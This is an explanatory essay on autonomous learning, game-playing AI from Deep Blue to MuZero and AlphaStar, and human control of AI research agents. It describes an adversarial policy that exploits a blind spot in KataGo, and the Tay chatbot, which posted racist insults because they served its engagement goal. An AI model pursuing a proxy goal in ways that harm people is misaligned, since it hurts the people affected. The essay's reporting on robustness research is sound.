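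In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe this arrangement as outsourcing learning to human experts. Engineers collect the data, decide the order of training and check the results. Once the model is in use, it learns essentially nothing more, although it keeps encountering cases unlike those in its training data. A toddler with a new toy can handle it at random, watch another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what to do with it, and can switch between these without an engineer.

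Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. The first, *System A*, learns by observation, building a model that predicts what it will see next. The second, *System B*, learns by acting and finding out what happens. A's predictions let B plan instead of trying everything, and B's actions can provide better data for A. Programs such as DeepMind's MuZero already combine the two in games, but engineers fix in advance how the two are combined.

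*System M*, short for meta-control, would take over that job. It would monitor simple signals, such as A's uncertainty or the size of its prediction errors, and use them to connect and disconnect the other parts. If A's predictions were failing, for instance, M might have B explore. If both had enough new material, M might pause action and replay memories, much as an animal's brain goes over recent experience during sleep, when most of its senses and movements are cut off. At present, research scientists, engineers and students do System M's work.

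Dupoux and colleagues would have Systems A and B learn, while System M followed an innate table of rules that stayed fixed during the system's life. A process resembling evolution would improve the table from one generation of systems to the next, but people would still design the environments and the measure of fitness that drives this evolution. The system would therefore choose what to learn by criteria it hadn't chosen. Their proposal is only a blueprint, and they think that fully autonomous learning across a broad range of activities is probably decades away.

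### Machines that choose their own practice

Researchers have been building parts of such a system for many years. One method is to give the agent a *curiosity reward*. The agent predicts what will happen after each action and earns more reward when its prediction is worse. Situations it already understands no longer earn it a reward, so it looks for new ones.

In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. It learned to get through about 30% of the first level. The next year, in a study of 54 environments, Yuri Burda and colleagues found that curious agents often did well at games without seeing the score. This is partly because dying sends the agent back to the start, which it has already seen many times. Game designers also try to show players something new as they progress, so games may be unusually favourable to this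 method. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, they learned to keep the ball in play for very long rallies, because beating the opponent would have ended the novelty they were rewarded for.

A well-known problem with rewarding prediction errors is that an agent may watch television static forever, because static is random and can't be predicted. When Burda's team put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel at random, the agent took much longer to learn its way through.

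*Learning progress* is a better signal in this case. The agent looks for activities in which its errors are shrinking or its success rate is rising, rather than those in which it makes the most errors. It makes no progress on static, because its predictions never improve, or on activities it has already mastered.

Suppose a robot arm can practise three skills, and it compares its last 100 attempts at each with the 100 before that (invented figures):

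| Skill | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Stacking two blocks | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Building a five-block tower | 0% | 5% | 5 points |

The robot divides 90% of its practice in proportion to progress and splits the other 10% evenly, so that it keeps checking all three skills. Stacking accounts for 20 of the 25 points of progress, so it gets 0.9 × 20/25 + 0.1/3, or about 75% of the practice. The tower gets 21% and picking up a block gets 3%. A robot that always practised its worst skill would spend all its time on the tower.

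Later the robot stacks two blocks 94% of the time, up from 92%, and its success with the tower has risen from 20% to 38%. It still shows no progress at picking up a block. The same rule now gives the tower about 84% of the practice and stacking 12%. The robot has moved from an easier skill to a harder one without a teacher, although people chose the three skills and decided what counted as success.

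Under this rule, luck can also look like progress. If the robot's true success rate at a skill stays at 50%, two sets of 100 attempts will typically differ by about seven points by chance. More attempts would give a more reliable measurement, but the robot would take longer to detect real improvement.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested a form of learning progress on a Sony robot dog in experiments published in 2007. They put the robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could bite or hit. Its behavior developed in an order that nobody had programmed. It first acted more or less at random, then went through periods of concentrating on one kind of action, and eventually bit the things it could bite and hit the things it could hit.

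Other agents set their own goals. For example, an agent might pick a position for a cup on a table, try to move the cup there, and reward itself according to how close it gets. It can favour goals that it reaches about half the time, or positions in which it has rarely seen the cup. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues gave simulated robots no specific goals and rewarded them for developing behaviours that an observer could easily tell apart. Some of the robots learned to walk and jump without any reward for doing either.

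*PowerPlay*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, goes further by having a program invent the tasks as well. The program keeps a problem solver and a list of every task the solver can do. It searches for a new task together with a change to the solver, trying the simplest combinations first. It accepts a combination only if the old solver fails at the new task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do everything on the list. It then adds the task to the list and repeats the search.

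The last check stops the program from forgetting old skills while learning new ones, though checking takes longer as the list grows. Searching for simple combinations first keeps each new task just beyond what the program can do. But nothing requires the tasks to be useful, so a program could forever invent slightly different puzzles that nobody else would want to solve. In the first experiments, small neural networks built up collections of invented tasks and often reused parts of earlier solutions, but the tasks were very simple.

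Most of the successes come from simulations and games. Dupoux and colleagues note that curiosity-like rewards have found only limited use in robotics, and that nobody has yet combined the methods into a system that learns autonomously. The experiments show that a machine can choose what to practice from a set of options, and sometimes choose well, but not that this produces anything like human generality.

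### Should the definition require choice?

One objection is that people don't freely choose what to learn either. Evolution gives babies an interest in faces and voices. Parents and schools then decide much of what children study, and employers do the same for adults. If a machine fails the test because its makers wrote its curiosity rule, people may fail it too.

The requirement doesn't have to involve complete freedom. According to a commentary in a collection by Duch and others, autonomy is always autonomy *from* something. An agent can be autonomous from its surroundings, meaning it doesn't just react to them, or from other agents that want to influence it. A schoolchild who decides which chapter to revise has some autonomy from the teacher, even if evolution influenced the choice. But if autonomy is a matter of degree, the robot arm with three skills also has a little. A definition of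 AGI would therefore have to specify how wide a range of choices the system needs.

Choosing what to learn may also have little to do with ability. The robot arm chooses but can hardly do anything. A medical student on a set course chooses little of what they study and may still be very clever. It would be strange to call the robot arm more intelligent than the student just because it chooses more of what it learns.

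Choosing a goal is different from choosing what to learn in order to reach it. If a company tells an employee to find customers in Japan, the employee may decide to learn Japanese, study import rules or look for a local partner. Making these choices well takes intelligence. A system that needed someone to list every skill in advance would be much less useful, especially if nobody knew what the list should contain. Deciding whether to care about Japanese customers at all, however, is choosing a goal. Loukides's example of preferring chess to Go is also about a system's goals, while the robot arm and System M mainly choose how to learn. The case for including choice in a definition of intelligence seems much stronger for choosing how to learn than for choosing goals.

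That kind of choice is also easier to measure than a preference for chess over Go, because there is no comparable way to judge that preference right or wrong. An examiner could give two copies of a system the same materials and time, let one choose its own practice and give the other a random schedule, then test both on tasks that neither knew about. The difference in their results would show how much the choices helped. The examiner would still have to pick the final tasks, so the result would depend on what the examiner thought worth learning. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, players must work out the goal themselves, but the designers chose it beforehand.

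The hardest case for the definition is a machine that can learn any profession in an afternoon but never chooses anything for itself. It could transform the economy, and it would be odd to deny that it was generally intelligent just because it waited for instructions. Its makers might even have designed it to wait. Dupoux and colleagues warn that systems with more freedom to explore are harder to keep to their intended goals. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by rating autonomy separately from generality.

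A defender of the definition could reply that the machine depends on people to notice what needs learning, so part of the intelligence is theirs. Chollet makes a similar point about the engineer who writes a solution into a program. But suppose someone adds a few lines of software that repeatedly prompt the machine to choose what to learn next. If it chooses well, it already had the ability to choose and wasn't using it. If it chooses badly, it lacks a useful ability, and the defender has a better case. The quality of the choices therefore matters more than whether anyone has switched on the software.

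### Who sets the questions for AI research agents?

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, and choosing a good question is a large part of that work. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI states that its staff, not its agents, choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to expand, halt or release a system. The company had just announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* explains that this is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

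The agents do a lot of work within those limits. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the research questions came from agents.

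Anthropic has compared models with people at choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news's summary of the results, the best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The summary also says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach has reached a dead end. These comparisons test how well a model chooses steps toward a goal that someone else has set.

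The reason people still set the overall direction is less clear. The agents may not be good enough at choosing problems, or the companies may not want to let them. Anthropic has sketched possible futures for AI development, and The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on the path where efficiency keeps rising and humans keep control of the direction. A company might keep humans in control even if its agents could choose excellent problems. To find out whether they can, it could let agents and researchers each propose projects, fund some from both groups, and have judges compare the results without knowing who proposed what.

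## What did mastering chess and Go show?

People picked the game and decided what counted as a win for the chess and Go programs that beat human champions, so the programs never chose what to learn. Their victories are therefore evidence about mastering a given task, or at most about learning one. The strength of that evidence depends on how each program found its moves.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran a very large tree search using 480 custom chess chips. It could examine up to 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it typically searched about 12 half-moves ahead (six moves for each side), and much further along forcing lines such as a series of checks.

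Speed alone couldn't have done this. With 35 legal moves in each position, 12 half-moves make about 3.4 × 10^18 sequences, which would have taken Deep Blue more than 500 years to search. *Alpha-beta pruning* avoids most of that work. If the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then sees that another move lets the opponent win a queen, it can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because one strong reply is enough to make that move worse. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to search only about twice the square root of the full number of sequences. That is about 4 billion positions, which would have taken Deep Blue less than 20 seconds.

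At the end of each line of play it searched, Deep Blue scored the position with a formula that combined about 8,000 features, such as king safety. Engineers and grandmasters chose the features and set many of their weights by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports that the machine also analysed many human games to adjust the formula. This chess knowledge would not have helped it play Go.

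Kasparov had won an earlier match in 1996. In the rematch he won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last. Six games are weak evidence of which player was stronger, but later programs on ordinary computers removed any doubt.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was unimpressed by how the field had mastered chess. In a 1997 book review for *Science*, he took up Kronrod's comparison of chess with the fruit fly. He wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding flies to race, they would have some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies". He thought chess was still worth studying, but competitions rewarded playing strength, which builders could increase with faster hardware without finding out how a human master plays well after considering very few positions. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing power.

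### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Deep Blue's approach didn't work in Go because there were too many legal moves to search that way and nobody could write a formula that scored positions well. Plaat recalls that his generation of researchers had learned to check every move, in case a harmless-looking one concealed an attack. *Monte Carlo tree search*, introduced in 2006, instead sampled some lines of play and skipped others. It made Go programs much stronger, though not strong enough to beat champions.

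DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions trained on examples. One network learned to predict human experts' moves from about 30 million positions, then improved through self-play. Another learned to estimate who would win, using 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. During a match, the first network suggested moves for the search to examine, and the second helped to judge the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, a result experts had expected to be at least ten years away. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

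*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games. Its program, AlphaZero, has one network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (**p**) and a forecast of the result (v).

1. *Search.* The program follows 800 imagined lines from the current position. At each point it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
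2. *Move.* It picks a move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it. These probabilities are called **π**.
3. *Score.* At the end of the game, the result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. *Learn.* The program adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖², where the sum runs over every move a.

The first term is large when the network's forecast of the result was wrong. The second is large when the network gave low probabilities to moves that the search ranked highly. The third keeps the parameters small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games, and c sets the weight of this term.

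Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10% (invented figures). The search tries both, finds that B keeps leading to better positions, and uses 560 of its 800 lines to explore B. The target for B is now 70%, so the network learns to rate B more highly in similar positions. The next search then starts from better suggestions and can find even better moves. The program needs no teacher because its search usually chooses slightly better moves than the network's first guess, and the final scores steer both toward moves that win games.

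AlphaZero played about 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. Someone who played ten games a day for 80 years would play about 292,000, so the chess training amounts to roughly 150 such lifetimes. The chess training took only hours because 5,000 specialised processors generated games at once.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws, and AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

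During play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero's search was closer to the selective search McCarthy had hoped for, although AlphaZero had first used an enormous amount of computing in training.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search still used the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of this with three learned functions in a program called MuZero:

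- s₀ = h(observations) turns the board or screen into an internal state.
- (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ) takes the previous state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state.
- (**p**ₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ) predicts which actions are promising from that state and how much reward will follow.

In training, MuZero made these predictions for five steps ahead, then compared them with the actual rewards and the moves its searches rated highest. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions.

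MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. It did this without being given the rules, except for a list of legal moves in the actual position on the board, which it did not receive for the positions it simulated.

The training data for Atari came to 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that needed less data used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and still reached a median of 731%.

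### The case that this was progress towards AGI

From Deep Blue to MuZero, the programs needed less and less help from people and played more and more games.

| System | What people supplied about the game | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, thousands of features, many of their weights | Chess |
| AlphaGo | Rules and millions of positions from human games | Go |
| AlphaZero | Rules | Chess, shogi, Go |
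| MuZero | Legal moves in the actual position, and the score | The same three and 57 Atari games |

Chess was a difficult second game for a method built for Go. A Go stone stays where the player puts it and mainly affects its neighbours, and the rules are the same everywhere on the board. In chess, a queen can cross the board in one move, and pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero nevertheless used the same network design for both games. Silver and colleagues changed only one setting, the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

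Demis Hassabis told the writer Martin Ford that games were "just our training domain" and that DeepMind wanted general algorithms for real-world problems. On this view, the score against Lee Sedol matters less than how little DeepMind had to change the program to play a different game.

### The case against

AlphaZero's algorithm was general enough to learn chess, shogi and Go, but each trained copy could play only one of them. Learning chess did not help the program learn shogi, since each copy began with random play.

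AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out that the program can compute the exact board position after each move, which is easy to arrange for a board game and extremely difficult elsewhere. Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the successes of self-play had come in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn basic physics in a simulation, but the simulation misses details of how surfaces behave when they touch, so the arm has to practise screwing a cap onto a real bottle. Samothrakis and colleagues argue that giving a program a perfect model in advance already solves a large part of the problem.

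MuZero is a partial answer to this objection, since it learned its own model. But it did so by playing the real game as often as it liked, and that game was software that never broke and was easy to restart. The learned model also seems to have been less accurate in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it could search for up to 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit of extra search was small and stopped at about 100 simulated lines of play, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to errors in the model.

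Hassabis himself made a similar point in December 2018, a year before MuZero. In a VentureBeat interview reposted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, he called board games "quite easy in some ways", because the effect of each move is precisely defined and easy to learn. He thought the real world was much trickier to model and said there was "much further to go". This is compatible with his remark to Ford, because a training ground is usually easier than the real task.

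The remaining objection is that people had to set the goal. Chess has an obvious one, but a self-driving car has to balance arriving promptly, obeying the law and protecting life when these aims conflict, and someone has to express that balance as a number. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose goal was to engage people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist insults, which served that goal because they drew engagement. Chollet's point that unlimited practice can produce skill also applies to a system that practiced on 44 million games.

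### How far should a win change anyone's mind?

For anyone who knew how Deep Blue worked, its victory over Kasparov was hardly evidence of general intelligence, because a special-purpose search machine was about as likely to beat him as a generally intelligent one.

AlphaZero is a more interesting case because the question is about the method. Nobody thinks that the finished chess player is generally intelligent, but the way it learned might still work for much else. Here are three possibilities, with the probabilities that someone might have given them when the method had mastered only Go (all the figures in this part are illustrative):

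| The method works for | Before | Chance that it also masters chess and shogi | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most things people do | 5% | 90% | 9% |
| Only tasks with a clear score and unlimited cheap practice | 45% | 90% | 81% |
| Only Go | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.5. The chess and shogi results nearly double the probability that the method is broadly useful, so they are some evidence for it. But the whole increase comes from ruling out the idea that the method works only for Go. The first two possibilities predict the results equally well, so their ratio stays at 1 to 9, and the probability in the first row could not rise above 10% even if AlphaZero mastered every board game.

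A different kind of success could distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose the method produced a robot that could cook in strangers' kitchens after a few days of practice. If that had a 90% chance of happening under the first possibility and a 5% chance under each of the others, success would raise the probability of the first from 9% to 64%.

DeepMind's later work fits the middle row fairly well. AlphaTensor (2022) used a version of AlphaZero to search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers, and AlphaProof (2024) used a related method to prove theorems in a formal language. Both tasks are valuable and neither is a game in the ordinary sense, but a computer can check every answer exactly with little computation. Quanta Magazine had suggested in 2018 that a program might learn to fold proteins by trying to beat its own best score. AlphaFold, DeepMind's very successful program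 for predicting protein structures, instead learned mainly from structures that biologists had already measured.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program that learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and it plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, the *adversary*, trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to see which moves KataGo would consider, but it couldn't look inside the network. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

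The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. That looks like a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This one found a real weakness by leading KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

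This adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play well beyond human strength. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

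Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

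KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and tried two others, training new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives results when the defender examined about 65,000 positions per move.

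| Defence | Wins for a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training from hand-made ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

KataGo's developer had suggested that large rings were hard for the program to judge because its usual network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation with the vision transformer, which doesn't work that way, and found the same weakness. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter certain strategies.

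The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took few resources. But the programs failed to learn the general idea. A program that had learned to deal with one shape of ring could still lose to another, even though the different rings look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to handle.

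KataGo can still fairly be called a strong player despite these losses. People have blind spots too, and nobody has been able to look for them by playing millions of games against an unchanging copy of a human player. But a strong human who lost to this trick would probably work out what had happened and avoid it next time, whereas KataGo repeats the mistake until its developers retrain it. The attacks are therefore evidence against the premise that anything that plays Go superbly must understand it as people do. They are weaker evidence about AI in other fields, because Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

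### The AI effect

The complaint that sceptics drop a test once a machine passes it is called the *AI effect*. McCarthy, who criticised both sides of the dispute, reportedly complained that once something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is a good test of the charge because he stated his view in advance. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. By 1996, after an early version of Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter was saying that he no longer believed chess required thought. He compared playing chess without thinking to flying without flapping one's wings.

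Hofstadter did change his standard, but he could explain why. His prediction assumed that there was only one way to play chess that well, and Deep Blue's builders had shown him another. He concluded only that a machine could match Kasparov's results without thinking, not that Kasparov wasn't thinking. We can only guess what a test measures until someone solves it and we can check our guess against the solution.

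What people learn from a solved test can also raise their opinion of machines. Many had thought that good judgement in Go depended on a human kind of intuition that no program could acquire. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, through practice, acquired a substitute that worked better than human intuition.

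## What did AlphaStar's success at StarCraft show?

In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole board, which is one reason critics thought success at those games showed little about intelligence elsewhere. In StarCraft II, a video game about running an economy and an army, players act at the same time and can't see the whole map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but people still disagreed about how much strategy it had learned and how much of its success came from fast, precise control.

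### Why StarCraft looked harder

In a standard match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings, technology and fighting units. Each player picks one of three species (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which the game calls races. A player who loses every building loses the game.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the program, lists several difficulties:

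- *Hidden information.* Players see enemy units only near their own, so they have to send scouts.
- *Real time.* The game doesn't pause while a player thinks.
- *Many possible actions.* AlphaStar had about 10^26 to choose from at each step, compared with about 250 in Go.
- *Delayed consequences.* A game can last up to an hour, and an early decision may not pay off until near the end.
- *No best strategy.* As in rock-paper-scissors, every plan loses to some other plan.

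*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the original StarCraft has about 10^1685 possible states, compared with 10^170 for Go.

AlphaZero's kind of tree search doesn't work in StarCraft in its usual form, because a program can't search ahead from a position it can only partly see. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar didn't search. Its neural network took in everything it had observed so far and directly produced the next action. Earlier StarCraft programs had never beaten even strong amateurs, although some performed tens of thousands of actions a minute or saw the whole map at once.

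### How AlphaStar learned

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of AlphaStar. The researchers first trained a network to predict each human action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. After this imitation training, the network already played better than 84% of ranked players.

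The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding it for winning. An agent learning by trial and error tends to abandon good ideas too early. If it has learned to fight with ground units, it will fly its first aircraft badly and lose, so it learns not to build aircraft. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the agent for straying too far from the imitator's choices. They also sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game.

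A smaller experiment, with one race on one map, shows how much the human games mattered. On a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0, an agent trained without human data scored 149, while the game's own "very easy" opponent scored 418. An agent trained only to imitate human games scored 936, and one trained by reinforcement learning with all the human data scored 1,540. Longer training might have helped the agent trained without human data, but AlphaStar, unlike AlphaGo Zero, depended on human examples.

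The reinforcement learning took place in a *league* of agents, because ordinary self-play can go round in circles. An agent that always plays rock will lose to a newer version that plays paper, which will lose to one that plays scissors, which will lose to rock again. To stop agents forgetting how to beat old strategies, the researchers saved frozen copies of them as future opponents. They also gave the agents more practice against the copies that beat them most. If x is an agent's chance of beating a particular copy, then

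chance of playing that copy = (1 − x)^p ÷ the sum of (1 − x)^p over all the copies.

A larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. For example, if p is 2 and an agent beats three old copies 95%, 50% and 20% of the time (invented figures), it will play them in about 0.3%, 28% and 72% of these games. In the small experiment, mixing such games with self-play raised an agent's average win rate against its toughest earlier version from 46% to 71%.

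Saved copies are useful only if they include the right opponents, so the league also had agents whose job was to find weaknesses. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) compares them to a friend who helps a player improve by exposing flaws, not by trying to beat everyone. The league trained twelve agents at once:

- Three *main agents*, one for each race, tried to beat everyone.
- Three *main exploiters* tried to beat the current main agents.
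- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, the system saved a copy for them to practise against, then reset the exploiter to the imitator. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 saved players. The exploiters found weaknesses much as the adversary that later beat KataGo did, but they did so during training, when the main agents could still learn from their losses.

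### The first matches and the dispute over speed

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results the following month. The matches used one map and only the Protoss race, which TLO didn't normally play. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while human players have to move a camera. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to use the camera, although DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days.

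DeepMind published a graph in which AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. StarCraft players quickly objected that the averages were misleading. People make many redundant clicks, and TLO's total was high partly because he held down keys that repeat a command. AlphaStar could concentrate its actions in the moments that mattered, and its limits allowed up to 50 actions in five seconds. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

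AlphaStar's precision was also an issue. *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* (Madan, 2020) describes how it used Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance. AlphaStar let the front row take some damage, then teleported those Stalkers to the back just before they died. People use the same tactic, but they can't do it as accurately with a large army. Because the tactic was already familiar, a win that depends on it is mostly evidence of good control.

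DeepMind changed the limits for the next version, with TLO's help. The new AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements, though the game could count one of these actions as up to three. Playing Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute by the game's count, slightly more than its human opponents' 165, but its peak of 587 was far below their 1,814. TLO, by then a co-author of the research, said the matches felt fair and AlphaStar's control was excellent but not superhuman.

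Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the speed limit mattered. Halving it hardly changed an agent's rating (from 1,540 to 1,536), while removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. They suggest that agents without a limit focused too much on perfecting small manoeuvres and too little on learning different strategies. This is good evidence that AlphaStar didn't need extreme speed to beat other programs. It is weaker evidence about games against people, and it doesn't separate the effect of good decisions from that of accurate clicking.

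Madan points out that even the newer version of AlphaStar could select an object when only a few of its pixels were visible at the edge of the screen. He would rather compare AI with people who can slow the game down and time each action exactly, as some players already do to set records in older games. Any remaining difference would then be easier to attribute to strategy.

### The Grandmaster result

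The new version played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, against people who had agreed to take part. The table gives its results in the final evaluation.

| AlphaStar's race | Games won | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, and above those of 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. That leaves about 180 players at or above AlphaStar's level. The researchers checked their rating method on TLO's recent games and got a rating of 6,334, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best. So AlphaStar was extremely good but, unlike AlphaGo in Go, had not surpassed the best human players.

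### Did it understand strategy?

A few days after the *Nature* paper appeared, a former follower of professional StarCraft published *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* on the forum LessWrong. The author was impressed that reinforcement learning (RL), or learning by trial and error, had worked at all in such a large game, since this required AlphaStar to learn useful concepts, such as attacking a particular unit or staying out of its range, and not just which key to press.

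But the author thought AlphaStar was missing the "strategy" part of real-time strategy. It had a few solid plans for each race and carried them out superbly, but it seldom changed them in response to its opponent. The author attributed this to a lack of causal reasoning, meaning thoughts like "if I did X, they could do Y, so I should do something else". The league could produce similar behaviour by training an agent to do Y, which would then beat the agents that did X until they changed. That takes a huge amount of practice, and it gives AlphaStar no good answer to a strategy that never arose in training.

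Building placement was the clearest example. One badly placed building makes little difference, but the layout of a whole base matters a great deal when an army has to get in or out. In one game AlphaStar trapped its own units behind its factories. Terran factories can lift off and fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one and then started rebuilding it before the units could leave. A reader who looked up the recording found that this version of AlphaStar came from the middle of training, although it was already rated in the top 0.5% of players.

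The essay also claims that AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied too much on early attacks, leaving its Terran and Protoss agents unprepared for a human Zerg player who builds a powerful army later in the game. That is plausible, but the final *Nature* results don't show it. AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss agents won 20 of 27 games against Zerg players and 23 of 33 against the other races. The samples are small, and most of these opponents were less skilled than the best Zerg players, so the weakness may still have existed.

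Some readers questioned the explanation more than the examples. One asked what "genuine causal reasoning" meant. AlphaZero's network can play Go at a professional level without search, even in positions it never saw in training, so it isn't just looking up memorised moves. If causal reasoning is a kind of computation, training might eventually produce it in a network like AlphaStar's. Another reader argued that coping with an enormous number of possible situations is progress towards AGI, because the real world has even more of them.

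The second reply seems right as far as it goes, since a generally intelligent system must be able to cope with large problems, but that ability isn't enough. The dispute over the first reply would be easier to settle if it were about behaviour. An examiner could double the cost of one important unit, tell AlphaStar and human players about the change, and see who adjusted their plans without further practice. The human players would probably adapt at once. If AlphaStar carried on as before, that would be a serious limitation, whether or not anyone called it a lack of causal reasoning.

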